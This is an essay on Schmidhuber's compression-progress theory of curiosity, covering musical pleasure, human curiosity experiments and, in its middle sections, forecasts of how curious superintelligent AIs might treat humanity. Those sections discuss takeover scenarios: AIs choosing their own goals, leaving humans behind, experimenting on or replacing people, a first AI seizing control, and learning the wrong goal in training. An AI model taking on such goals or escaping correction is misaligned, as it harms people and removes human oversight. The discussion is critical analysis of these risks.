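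In *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, Cheung and colleagues (2019) studied how listeners' enjoyment of chords from pop songs depends on both surprise and how unsure they are about what comes next. The analysis covered 80,000 chords from 745 songs, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (2019). Listeners got the most pleasure from surprising chords when they had felt sure of what was coming, and from expected chords when they had felt unsure. Gold and colleagues found signs of the same pattern and interpreted it as a reward for learning, since a surprise corrects a confident prediction and an expected note confirms an uncertain one.

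But Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, found the reverse when they asked two large groups of people to choose between melodies. Participants preferred larger surprises in more uncertain melodies and smaller surprises in less uncertain ones. They too interpret their result as support for the idea that musical pleasure comes from learning. If opposite results can both support this idea, neither tests it well. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how much each listener learned from the music and compare that with how much the listener enjoyed it.

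Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, used sounds that match Schmidhuber's examples unusually well. They tested 32 people and 12 budgerigars, which could turn on different sounds by standing on a mat or landing on a perch. One sound repeated a single pattern of ten tones, another put the tones in random order, and a third switched to a new pattern after every four repetitions. The third always offers something new to learn, so a learner in search of compression progress should prefer it. Here is how long each visit lasted on average:

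| Sound | Bits per tone | People | Budgerigars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single repeated pattern | 0.35 | 5.50 s | 93.7 s |
| Changing patterns | 1.87 | 6.28 s | 109.5 s |
| Random order | 3.50 | 6.12 s | 78.9 s |
| Silence | – | 5.86 s | 129.2 s |

People and birds both spent more time with the changing patterns than with the other sounds. For people, however, the difference between changing patterns and random tones was only a sixth of a second, and the birds spent the most time with silence. A preference for moderate complexity would also explain why both favored the changing patterns.

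### Objections

The obvious objection is that people return to works they know by heart. One reply is that a rich work still has something left to find, such as an unnoticed bass line. That may be true of a Bach fugue, but it is less convincing for a nursery rhyme. Another reply is that people may forget parts of a song and enjoy relearning them. But in Schmidhuber's formula, forgetting loses as many bits of compression as relearning regains, so the net reward is zero. A familiar song can remain beautiful in his theory, but it produces no curiosity reward once its beauty stops increasing.

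*A computational model of aesthetic value* (Brielmann and Dayan, 2021) avoids this problem by adding a second source of pleasure. In its model, a thing's value comes partly from how easily you can process it now and partly from learning, measured by how much the experience improves your ability to process what you expect to encounter later. A familiar song can therefore keep giving pleasure after you have stopped learning from it. In simulations, a simple version of the model reproduced existing findings on repetition, complexity and symmetry. But the model can attribute rising liking to ease and falling liking to a lack of learning, so a good fit doesn't prove that learning contributes to people's pleasure.

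A related complaint is that the theory leaves out meaning, memories and company. Schmidhuber excludes some of these on purpose. If you love a song because it was playing during your first kiss, he counts that as pleasure from external rewards, and he treats an artist's desire for praise or money the same way. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (2023) likewise separates memories and associations from the pleasure from musical expectations. This division is reasonable, but it means compression progress is at most one of several reasons people love a song.

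Stories are harder to set aside, because much of the pleasure seems to come from the work itself. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* points out that Brielmann and Dayan designed their model mainly for sights and sounds, and it doesn't cover theme, character or plot. Schmidhuber could reply that a good novel helps readers make sense of people they have known, and so compresses their memories of those people. That is plausible for some novels, but nobody knows how to measure the compression.

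A reporter in The New Atlantis asks where the compression is in Jackson Pollock's painting *Autumn Rhythm*, and argues that even if fractals lie behind the pattern, people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber has a good reply, since in his theory the pleasure comes from getting from the long description to the short one, and a viewer needs the whole painting for that. The bigger problem is that he allows the progress to be subconscious, so you could claim that viewers found a hidden regularity in any painting they like and failed to find one in any painting they dislike. To rule this out, you would need to measure what viewers learned independently of what they liked.

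Another problem is that a trivial regularity can save as many bits as a deep one. One of general relativity's great early successes was to explain a small extra drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century. Correcting astronomers' tables for this drift would have saved very few bits. Noticing that your computer holds two copies of a one-gigabyte film saves about 8 billion bits, but no one would call that a great discovery. The many observations that relativity later explained don't solve the problem, because once the compressor contains a rule, new data that fits the rule earns no further reward. A better answer is that a deep law helps you find other laws, so an agent that plans ahead would value it. Brielmann and Dayan's model may handle the case more directly, because the second copy of the film teaches you hardly anything about what you will see in the future.

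Finally, explaining why people enjoy something doesn't show that it is valuable. Schmidhuber blurs the two when he says that a theory of good art must consider the observer and then asks what that observer should do to get the most pleasure. Evolution may explain why sugar tastes good, but that doesn't make sugar good for us. The theory also doesn't show that art and science are worth less than we thought, since a proof is just as correct if its discoverer wanted only the thrill. People also judge proofs by whether they are correct, and may judge novels by whether they are true to life. An agent rewarded only for saving bits would have reason to care about those standards only where they helped it save more.

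## Two forecasts: curious machines will leave us alone, or keep us because we interest them

An agent that cares only about saving bits has no built-in reason to treat people well or badly. Schmidhuber expects machines with this kind of drive to become much smarter than we are, but he still thinks we have little to fear from them. He says they will study us closely for a while, then lose interest and move into space. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, also argues that curiosity would make a superintelligence safe, but he thinks it would want to keep humanity around because humanity is interesting.

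### Schmidhuber's forecast

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview, Schmidhuber described the chance of badly made AI wiping us out as "Low for the next few months." He also thought it highly probable that, within the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days.

In his 2017 Scientific American essay, he expects such machines to expand into space, because space is hostile to people but suits robots, and the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. He predicts that self-copying robot factories will spread through the asteroid belt and transform the solar system, then the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. The AIs will probably travel as radio signals between transmitters and receivers, so they won't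 need the warp drives that novelists invented for short-lived human crews.

In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Juergen Schmidhuber*), he predicted that AIs will be scientists, fascinated at first by life and by their own origins in our civilization. Once they understand them, he expected, they will lose interest, as anyone does, and other AIs will then be their most interesting sources of information. He concluded that in the long run we can expect a kind of "protection through lack of interest".

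His later statements add details to the same outline. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, said that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization, though only specialist AI historians will want to know exactly who published what and when. According to the summary of *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI scientists will be motivated to protect life. In *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz asked him about his old prediction that people who stay human will no longer help shape the world. He replied that his opinion hadn't changed. He said that if you upload your mind to a computer but keep your two eyes and your small brain for nostalgic reasons, the expanded minds around you will ignore you.

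Schmidhuber assumes that the machines will have better things to do, not that they'll be kind, and he thinks films get their motives badly wrong. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), his example is *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains. Keeping a person alive takes far more power than the thirty watts or so that a brain runs on.

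### Which parts depend on the theory

The forecast rests on five premises, and only one of them follows from the compression-progress theory.

| Premise | Does it follow from the theory? |
| --- | --- |
| The smartest AIs will set their own goals | No. The theory describes a curious agent, but it doesn't show that people will build one or that it will do better than other AIs |
| Life will fascinate curious AIs only until they understand it | Yes |
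| Beings are mainly interested in others who share their goals | No. This is about cooperation and rivalry |
| Almost all matter and energy is in space | No. This is astronomy |
| Many AIs with different goals will compete | No. This is about who builds AIs and which ones survive |

The premise about fascination follows directly from the reward formula, which gives no reward for more of what the compressor already understands. Schmidhuber says that the machines will lose interest in life when they understand it, but the formula implies that they could turn to something else sooner, because an agent that maximizes its reward will compare life with whatever else it could study. If a year in the rainforest would save a million bits and a year spent on distant stars would save a billion, an agent that can do only one of them will choose the stars, however little it understands about the rainforest.

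Schmidhuber supports his claim that AIs will set their own goals by pointing to how babies learn. A baby learns by moving its hand and seeing what happens, he told Kantrowitz, not by downloading the web. In the 2024 talk he said that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals won't become as smart as those that have it. He may be right about experiments and practice tasks, but an agent can invent all its own tasks without choosing its ultimate goals. PowerPlay, for example, makes up its own problems, but its designer wrote the three conditions that a new problem has to meet. A designer could therefore let an AI explore freely and also penalize it for harming people. Schmidhuber would answer that other designers won't bother with the penalty, but that argument depends on competition between designers rather than on curiosity.

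Resources in space matter to a curious agent because it needs new data to keep earning reward, and more computing power helps it find patterns. These resources would matter just as much to an AI that wanted to make paper clips or win wars. Schmidhuber now expects the expansion to begin once a robot is just smart enough to learn to operate all existing machines, since such robots could build more of their own kind. He suggested to Kantrowitz that they might start on Mercury.

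### Interest in those who share our goals

In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, Schmidhuber gives a different reason to expect that AIs will ignore us. He says most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they can work with or compete against them. Politicians are mostly interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. Superintelligent AIs will likewise be interested in one another. He adds that being smarter than ants hasn't led us to kill them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. He made a similar point about fear to The Hindu, saying that a man's worst enemy and best friend are both other people, because people share goals, which can lead them to war or to love.

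This is plausible as a claim about friends and rivals, but it has nothing to do with learning. We use the word "interested" for both, so the change of subject is easy to miss. An entomologist may study ants for forty years without sharing any of their goals. An agent that follows Schmidhuber's formula would also study whatever lets it save the most bits, whether that is a rival, a frog or a volcano. Other AIs might well be the best thing to study, but that would be because they are complicated and keep changing, not because they share its goals. So the premise suggests at most that AIs won't want to fight us, and it gives no reason to think they will stop studying us.

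Even that doesn't make us safe, because two parties with no goals in common can still come into conflict if they need the same resources. A farmer who drains a marsh takes land the frogs need, and may never think about them. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether we could go the way of the Neanderthals, he said no, but he admitted that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they didn't know about. He replied only that we would at least avoid the silly conflicts of the movies, which doesn't rule out an accident. We would be safe from one only if the machines got what they need somewhere else, and a larger supply in space doesn't by itself mean that they would leave the supply here untouched.

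His account of altruism has a similar limit. If several robots face a task none of them can do alone, he told Kantrowitz, each has a selfish reason to help the others, especially when one of them is sick. He thinks people might call the extreme form of this "love". But this reason applies only between agents that need each other, so it would not lead AIs to help people once they can do everything people can do. Any care they showed us would have to come from somewhere else, such as values their designers gave them.

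### Competing AIs and the limits of friendliness

The 2011 interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they build general AI. Schmidhuber replied that all attempts to ensure there will be *only* provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He predicted that once someone posts a practical recipe for a self-improving AI that will accept any goal, many users will give it many different goals, often in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which AIs multiply. The survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good, since only survivors promote their values.

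This argument shows how hard it would be to make everyone build a provably friendly AI, but leaves open whether anyone could build one. A commenter below the interview pointed out that whoever finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. Schmidhuber probably doesn't think secrecy would be enough. Discussing malicious uses of AI in 2024, he said that there is no "us" who could prevent them, only 8 billion people with different opinions, some of them at war with each other.

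He also doubts that anyone can guarantee how a single AI will behave. He compares teaching an AI values to raising a child. We punish children when they burn ants with a lens, and they gradually adopt our values, but nobody can prove that a child who is smarter than its parents will always do the right thing. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which interviewed him in 2023, summarized his position as cautious optimism, with built-in limits on how far anyone can guarantee that advanced systems will have human values.

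The argument from competition is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that AIs will leave us alone. If competition determines which goals spread, the curious AIs may not win. An AI that puts all its resources into building more factories could outgrow one that puts half into science. If there are trillions of kinds of AI, as Schmidhuber expects, a single kind that wanted the Earth's surface for its machines could destroy us, even if most kinds found us boring. The others might be able to stop it, but on his account they wouldn't care enough about us to try.

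Another commenter on the 2011 interview pointed out that if an AI can become massively superhuman within days, the first one to do so might take over before it has any competitors. Someone else replied that the world is big, with large differences in power, and that an AI without physical means could face many practical obstacles. The disagreement matters for the forecast because a single dominant AI would have no other AIs to be interested in until it made some.

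### Why he finds this acceptable

Schmidhuber predicts in the 2017 essay that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, "But that's OK." He asks readers to see humans not as the crown of creation but our civilization as one step in the universe's progress toward higher complexity, with the next step comparable to the origin of life. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he doubts that being at the summit of creation is desirable and says we should be delighted to be part of such a gigantic process. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking about* (2026) reports that he was still making this case in a lecture in Croatia in May 2026, where he said humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence rather than its final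 stage.

For the nearer future, his reasons are more ordinary. He estimates that 95% of AI research aims to make people's lives easier, because companies can sell only what customers think is good for them. He worries more about hydrogen bombs, which can already destroy a city of ten million people without AI. He also expects people to cope well with no longer being the smartest. They already spend most of their working lives on what he calls luxury jobs, such as journalism or video blogging, which the species doesn't need to survive. He thinks they will keep inventing such jobs for one another while the smarter beings pursue their own interests.

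The forecast could be correct and the outcome still bad. A more complex universe isn't obviously a better one, since it might contain a great deal of suffering, or nobody who enjoys being there. The compression theory can't settle this because it only explains what observers like. Schmidhuber's calm also depends on his being right that the machines will leave us alone. If he is wrong, we would have to accept being an obstacle to them, which is much harder than accepting that we aren't the most important beings in the universe.

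### Musk's forecast

Musk presented his version in July 2023, in an online discussion about his new company. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes and criticizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. The best safety plan he could come up with was to build an AI that is maximally curious and truth-seeking and tries to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would favor humanity because humanity is "just much more interesting than not", as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars.

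He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, for two reasons. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and there was also the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. The idea is that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what being bad would involve, so a small disturbance could flip it into the opposite character.

Musk has since added beauty to truth and curiosity, but his argument still depends mostly on curiosity. An AI that values only truth could be satisfied with correct beliefs about a species that no longer exists. Beauty doesn't clearly help either, at least in Schmidhuber's sense, because human life doesn't have an especially short description.

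Schmidhuber's theory can make Musk's argument more exact by defining "interesting", which Musk doesn't do. A dead planet contains patterns to learn but rarely produces a new kind, whereas people keep coming up with new ones, from musical styles to religions. An agent that tries to maximize its curiosity reward over its whole life should therefore hesitate to destroy us, because we may keep providing that reward. It also can't bring us back if it later finds that it missed something, and in general it can never prove that it has found the shortest description of us. Keeping us might also take very little energy, since everything alive on Earth gets by on less than a billionth of the sun's light, if Schmidhuber's figure is right.

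### What a curious machine might do with people

Alexander feels "deep affection" for the plan and shares Musk's unease about building one culture's morality into an AI. But he thinks the plan wouldn't work, and would turn out badly if it did.

In his first objection, Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". An AI that finds people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. Even if it began by helping people flourish, it would eventually learn all it could from that. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, he writes, but once they had seen the result they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats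 struggle before they drown.

A curious machine that wanted to learn as much as possible would probably leave some people undisturbed and experiment on others. A defender of Musk could compare the first group to the gorillas that scientists watch for years without touching, because interference would spoil the data. Experiments would be useful because you often have to change something and compare the results to find out what causes what, which is why scientists use control groups. The curiosity reward doesn't depend on how the people being studied feel about it, so a designer who wants the machine to care about that has to add it separately.

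Alexander also doubts that the machine would need a working human society. It could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. If simplified people were easier to simulate, like the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, it could use those instead. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporize the originals, run its simulations, and finally take the Earth apart to build a giant particle accelerator.

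The compression theory offers a partial reply. If a machine simulates simplified people who follow rules it already knows, its compressor has little left to discover. Real people would be a better source of new patterns as long as they behaved in ways its model didn't capture. This answers the *SimCity* version of the argument, but not the version with exact copies. A detailed scan of someone's brain could contain many patterns the machine hasn't found yet, and a fast simulation would reveal them sooner than the living person would. So the theory gives the machine a reason to keep the information in our brains, but not necessarily our bodies or our society.

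His remaining examples concern what the machine would find interesting. After a thousand years of studying people, it might prefer intelligent lizard-people and replace us with them. Or the most complex thing about us might be how our fingerprints form, while our food culture is a boring result of a few taste receptors. The machine might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed us on sludge. The lizard-people example is weaker than it looks, because a machine with a whole solar system to work with could make lizard-people without getting rid of us. The fingerprint example is harder to answer, because Musk assumes that the machine will be interested in the same parts of human life that we value, and neither he nor the compression theory gives a reason to expect this.

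### Whether anyone could build one

Alexander's second objection is that developers can't simply write a goal into an AI. They reward some behavior and punish other behavior, and many different goals would lead to the same behavior during training. Suppose Musk rewarded an AI whenever it acted curious. It might explore the jungles of Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and pass every test of curiosity that anyone gave it. Alexander gives three goals that it might really have learned:

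- It might want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it's easy to know everything about empty space.
- It might be curious only about things that already exist. It might then ban people from having children, who would only make the world more complicated.
- It might take complexity as its measure of interest. Random noise is more complex than people, so it might replace people with noise.

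Schmidhuber's formula handles all three fairly well. An agent gets no reward for emptying the solar system, because the reward is for shortening its record of the past, and emptying the solar system leaves that record as it was. New children would bring new observations and perhaps new patterns. Noise brings no reward, as the example of the noisy screen showed. If developers could give an AI exactly this reward and be sure that it would pursue exactly that, these cases wouldn't be a problem. But Alexander argues that nobody knows how to do this. He also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "superstimulus", something that satisfies the definition extremely well but that people would find very boring. For compression progress, the obvious candidate is a manufactured puzzle that looks random until a key makes it simple.

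Alexander acknowledges that all AI companies face this difficulty, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it worse. AIs that follow orders are useful in ordinary office work, so developers can find and fix their problems before the systems become superintelligent. It's less clear what a maximally curious AI would do in an office, so developers might get less practice with one. Many researchers also hope that an AI slightly smarter than people will help them align the next one, but a curious AI might prefer to study insects. Getting curiosity slightly wrong would also be unusually bad, since an AI that has learned almost the right kind might want to vivisect us.

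Alexander's most convincing argument is that an obedient AI would let Musk correct his mistakes. Musk could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started cutting people up, but he couldn't undo the choice to build an AI whose only goal was to satisfy its curiosity. An obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, and Alexander respects Musk for not wanting to be a dictator. But he points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, indirectly and permanently. Alexander would rather have many AIs that follow many people's orders, with governments keeping one another in check as they do now. This resembles Schmidhuber's world of competing AIs, except that people are still in charge. It also assumes that developers can make AIs follow orders reliably, which Alexander said they hadn't yet managed.

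The Waluigi effect gives the plan little support. Alexander notes that OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi and that he has never seen it flip and start praising Hitler. If goals did flip that easily, curiosity could flip too, producing a machine that prefers boring moon dust to cities and sterilizes the Earth to make more of it.

He doesn't think curiosity is bad for an AI to have. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal, but says it can't be the whole plan for making AI safe.

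### Where the forecasts part

Schmidhuber and Musk both expect a curious superintelligence to find people fascinating at first, and expect that fascination to protect us while it lasts. But Schmidhuber thinks that most AIs will lose interest in us, and that we will then be safe because they will have no reason to bother with us. Musk's plan depends on the interest lasting, because nothing else in the plan protects us.

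Schmidhuber allows for some lasting interest from AIs that stay fascinated with life and from AI historians. But an AI historian could work from records, without any living people around. He points out that the 13,000 years since agriculture began are only about a millionth of the history of the universe. A historian's interest is therefore not enough for Musk's forecast, which requires a machine that wants humanity to continue.

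In the theory's terms, Schmidhuber treats life as having a limited stock of patterns that a good enough scientist will eventually use up. Musk's forecast holds only if people keep adding patterns fast enough to compete with everything else a superintelligence could study. New songs in a familiar style wouldn't be enough, and we would have to invent styles that the machine hadn't already worked out for itself.

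If a superintelligence could learn everything worth knowing about us in ten years, Musk's plan would protect us for ten years. If it needed a million years, Schmidhuber's AIs wouldn't leave us alone for a very long time, and we would have to hope that they treated us better than we treat the fruit flies we experiment on.

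## Whether human curiosity follows learning progress

Schmidhuber says AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anyone does, and Alexander bases his fruit fly example on how human scientists behave. Both reason from people to machines, so it matters whether people's curiosity really grows while they are learning and fades when they stop.

Schmidhuber proposed experiments in which volunteers would try to predict events that follow an unfamiliar pattern, and rate how rewarding this was as they got better at it. His theory predicts that the reward will peak when they are improving fastest and vanish once they stop improving. He also wanted neuroscientists to scan people's brains in similar experiments, to see whether the reward coincides with improvements in the brain's predictions.

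Most researchers have measured things that are easier to observe than enjoyment, such as how long a baby looks at a screen or which game an adult picks next. These measures are decent evidence of what attracts people, but they don't show how much people enjoy it.

### What babies look at

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 babies aged seven and eight months cartoon boxes that opened repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The odds of a toy varied from box to box. A statistical model estimated these odds from the events each baby had already seen and gave each new event a surprise value in bits. The babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and most likely to keep watching when its surprise value was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a 42% chance of happening.

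The effect was small and only just statistically significant. Each unit of squared distance from the average level of surprise raised the chance of looking away by 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 babies and three boxes, the figure was 31%.

Medium surprise differs from learning progress, although this finding is often taken as support for learning progress. Suppose the toy appears at random half the time. Each opening of the box will always carry about one bit of surprise, which is close to the level the babies preferred. A baby who simply preferred medium surprise would keep watching long after there was nothing left to learn.

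In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) used a model learner to calculate separately how surprising each event was, how predictable the sequence was overall, and how much the event improved the learner's model of the sequence. All three helped to explain where babies looked and for how long. Babies tended to stay with a sequence while they could learn a lot from it and to turn away when they couldn't, as Schmidhuber's theory predicts. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (2023) suggests that babies can even learn where the information will be. The first few items in its sequences were the most informative, and babies seemed to learn to give the later ones less weight.

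These studies calculate how much an ideal learner would have learned from each event, which may be more than the baby learned. They measure this by how far the event shifts the learner's beliefs, a quantity Baldi and Itti call Bayesian surprise. Unlike ordinary surprise, Bayesian surprise drops to almost nothing once a viewer has worked out that a screen shows only noise. Schmidhuber counts Baldi and Itti's work on where people look as evidence for his theory.

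*Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* (2023) found that the size of a child's change in belief correlated with the child's pupil response. This is better evidence about attention than about reward, because an event can change your beliefs a great deal and hold your attention without being enjoyable, as when a car swerves toward you.

### What adults and children choose to learn

The first study to look for an effect of learning progress on adults' choices did not find one. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2014), people chose freely among 64 games, then said how much they had improved at some of them. Their answers had almost no correlation with how much they had actually improved (0.10) or with which games they had chosen (−0.06). The answers did correlate with average performance (0.58), so people seem to have mistaken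 being good at a game for getting better at it. This was a hard test for the theory because hardly anyone improved much and some got worse.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, built a game with more to learn and measured progress from people's scores instead of their memories. The game had four families of cartoon monsters, and the 382 players had to guess which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth chose its food at random. After a short introduction to each family, players had 250 rounds to spend as they wished. About half were simply told to choose whatever they liked. The others were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test. Here is how they divided their rounds:

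| Monster family | Free to choose | Told to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature varies and decides the food | 33% | 21% |
| Two features vary, one decides | 21% | 19% |
| Two features vary, both decide | 22% | 23% |
| Food is random | 23% | 37% |

Neither group in the table seems to have chosen only to make progress. The players who were free to choose spent more time on the easiest family than on any other, and almost a quarter of their rounds on the random one. Part of this is an artifact of the game, since a player who had mastered all three rules by round 150 still had 100 rounds to play. The players who were told to learn did worse in one respect, since they spent over a third of their time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. They may have thought their low scores meant they had more to learn. Schmidhuber's 1990 machine, which earned reward for its errors, had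 the same weakness.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choices from the player's recent accuracy with each family and how much that accuracy had changed over the last 15 rounds. A model that used both measures predicted choices best for 71% of the players who were told to learn and 74% of those who were free to choose, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Players whose choices depended mainly on progress spent less time on the random family than those who simply sought out low scores, and more of them mastered all three rules (64% compared with 35%).

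This is the best-known evidence that adults follow learning progress, but the effect is modest. Storing 250 choices among four families takes 500 bits if you can't predict them at all, and about 350 on average if you use the two-factor model. Only about 17 of the 150 bits saved come from using both factors instead of whichever one worked better alone.

People also differed a lot in how closely they followed learning progress. The average weight that players gave to progress was only slightly above zero, and the spread was so wide that many players must have had negative weights, meaning that they were less likely to choose a family if their accuracy on it had recently changed. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns that group averages can hide how individuals explore.

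A smaller experiment reached a similar result with a different game. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, had 55 adults guess where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge. One character's hiding places were widely scattered, another kept moving to a new area, and the third was in between. Players got no reward for guessing correctly and could switch characters whenever they liked. When recent progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of leaving a character were 12% lower. When players left, a similar increase in expected progress raised the odds of choosing a character by 27%. A similar increase in novelty, meaning how little they had played with a character, raised those odds by 139%, though this effect faded as the game went on.

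The players liked the widely scattered character least, which fits the theory's prediction about noise. Poli, Meyer and colleagues used a similar game with 102 four-year-olds in *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024). The children also preferred characters that were newer and offered more progress, and those who cared more about progress learned better.

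Researchers still disagree about what counts as progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a learner should pay attention to how much its performance changes, whether it improves or worsens. By their measure, serving in tennis becomes more interesting if your serve suddenly gets much worse, perhaps because something has changed and you could learn what it is. Schmidhuber's formula, by contrast, gives a negative reward when a compressor gets worse. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between such interpretations.

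### Other explanations of curiosity

The oldest alternative to learning progress as an explanation of curiosity is novelty. Berlyne found in the 1950s that rats and people explore what is new to them, and later experiments showed that children play longer with new toys. In the hedge game, novelty also had a larger effect than progress on which character the adults chose next. But a taste for novelty can't fully explain curiosity, because it would draw people to an endless supply of new but meaningless things.

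A second possibility is that people are curious about whatever is uncertain or surprising to them. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) points out that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck watching the pattern of raindrops. In *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity* (2021), Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo tested this possibility with 55 children aged five to nine and 55 adults. Participants played with two candy machines, one of which gave more candy than the other. A squirrel interfered a third of the time, adding candy in one version of the game and stealing it in the other. After each turn, participants rated how much they wanted to know whether the squirrel had been involved.

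The answer would sometimes teach participants a lot about the machine and sometimes very little. Adults' curiosity rose strongly with how much they could expect to learn about the machine (a standardized slope of 0.52) and only weakly with how uncertain they were about it (0.11). For children, the slopes were 0.25 and 0.08. More surprising results, by the usual measure in bits, made both groups less curious. The experiment can't fully rule out uncertainty as an explanation for curiosity, because the answer would completely settle whether the squirrel had interfered, so uncertainty about that question equaled expected learning about it.

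Expected learning also differs slightly from progress because it concerns what you might find out next. This makes it closer to the 2026 version of Schmidhuber's theory than to the older one, in which interest depends on how fast a description is getting shorter now.

In the 1990s the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The best evidence for this comes from trivia questions. People are most curious about the answer when they are moderately confident that they know it, and less curious when they have no idea or are certain. Learning progress doesn't easily explain this curiosity. A single fact, such as the name of the hottest planet, leaves little room for gradual improvement and probably doesn't help you compress many other memories, yet curious people have accepted electric shocks to get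 information.

*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) makes this even harder to explain. It reports three experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, participants had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. The shorter task took about 3.4 seconds and the longer one about 11.5, so people doing the longer task learned the same fact at less than a third of the speed. Their average curiosity was 3.56 out of 7 for the slow answers and 3.53 for the fast ones. In the later experiments, people could skip the task, and extra effort affected whether they pursued the answer but not how curious they said they felt. The difference in delay was only about eight seconds, and a longer delay might matter more. But if curiosity is a feeling that tracks the speed of learning, the ratings should have differed at least somewhat.

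Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, ask instead what curiosity is for. They imagine an agent that will meet some things again and earn a reward if it responds to them correctly. It can't study everything, so it should study whatever would add most to the value of its knowledge. If everything is equally likely to come up again, it should study what it knows least about. If things it has met often are more likely to return, it should study something it already partly knows. The same agent can therefore prefer novelty in one environment and medium difficulty in another. Dubey and Griffiths report that, as they predicted, people's curiosity shifted with the environment.

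One criticism of an agent driven purely by learning progress is that it ignores how useful the knowledge is and how much time and effort it takes to learn. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't rule out learning progress as an explanation of human curiosity. People may have evolved to enjoy progress because what they were learning was usually useful.

### Which experiments can tell them apart

A liking for medium difficulty settles as little here as it did for music, and mastered games don't help much either, since none of the theories gives you a reason to keep playing. More useful cases are ones where the theories disagree:

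| What drives curiosity | A game of pure chance you know well | A game you have never seen | A half-learned game you will never need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | Boring | Attractive | Fairly boring |
| Uncertainty about results | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive |
| A gap in your knowledge | Attractive if you think you almost have it | Boring if you know nothing about it | Attractive |
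| Learning progress | Boring | Attractive if you expect to improve | Attractive while you improve |
| Expected usefulness | Boring | Attractive if you expect to need it | Boring |

The random monsters are an example of the first case, and they count against learning progress as the only motive. The other monsters are close to the last case, because knowing what a cartoon monster eats has no practical use. About 30% of the players who were free to choose and had no test coming still learned all three rules. This is some evidence that people like to learn things beyond their immediate use, though the players may also have wanted to do well at a task they were being paid to complete.

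Brain scans could help show whether learning progress itself is rewarding. Dubey and Griffiths cite several studies in which novel images activated parts of the brain that respond to reward, and other work links dopamine to the search for information. But Poli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew whether learning progress also activates these regions, so the neuroscience half of Schmidhuber's 2009 proposal was still unresolved.

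### Rising accuracy and saved bits

Almost all the experiments that favor learning progress measure whether people make fewer or smaller mistakes, not how many bits they save. So even these experiments don't show that people want to save bits.

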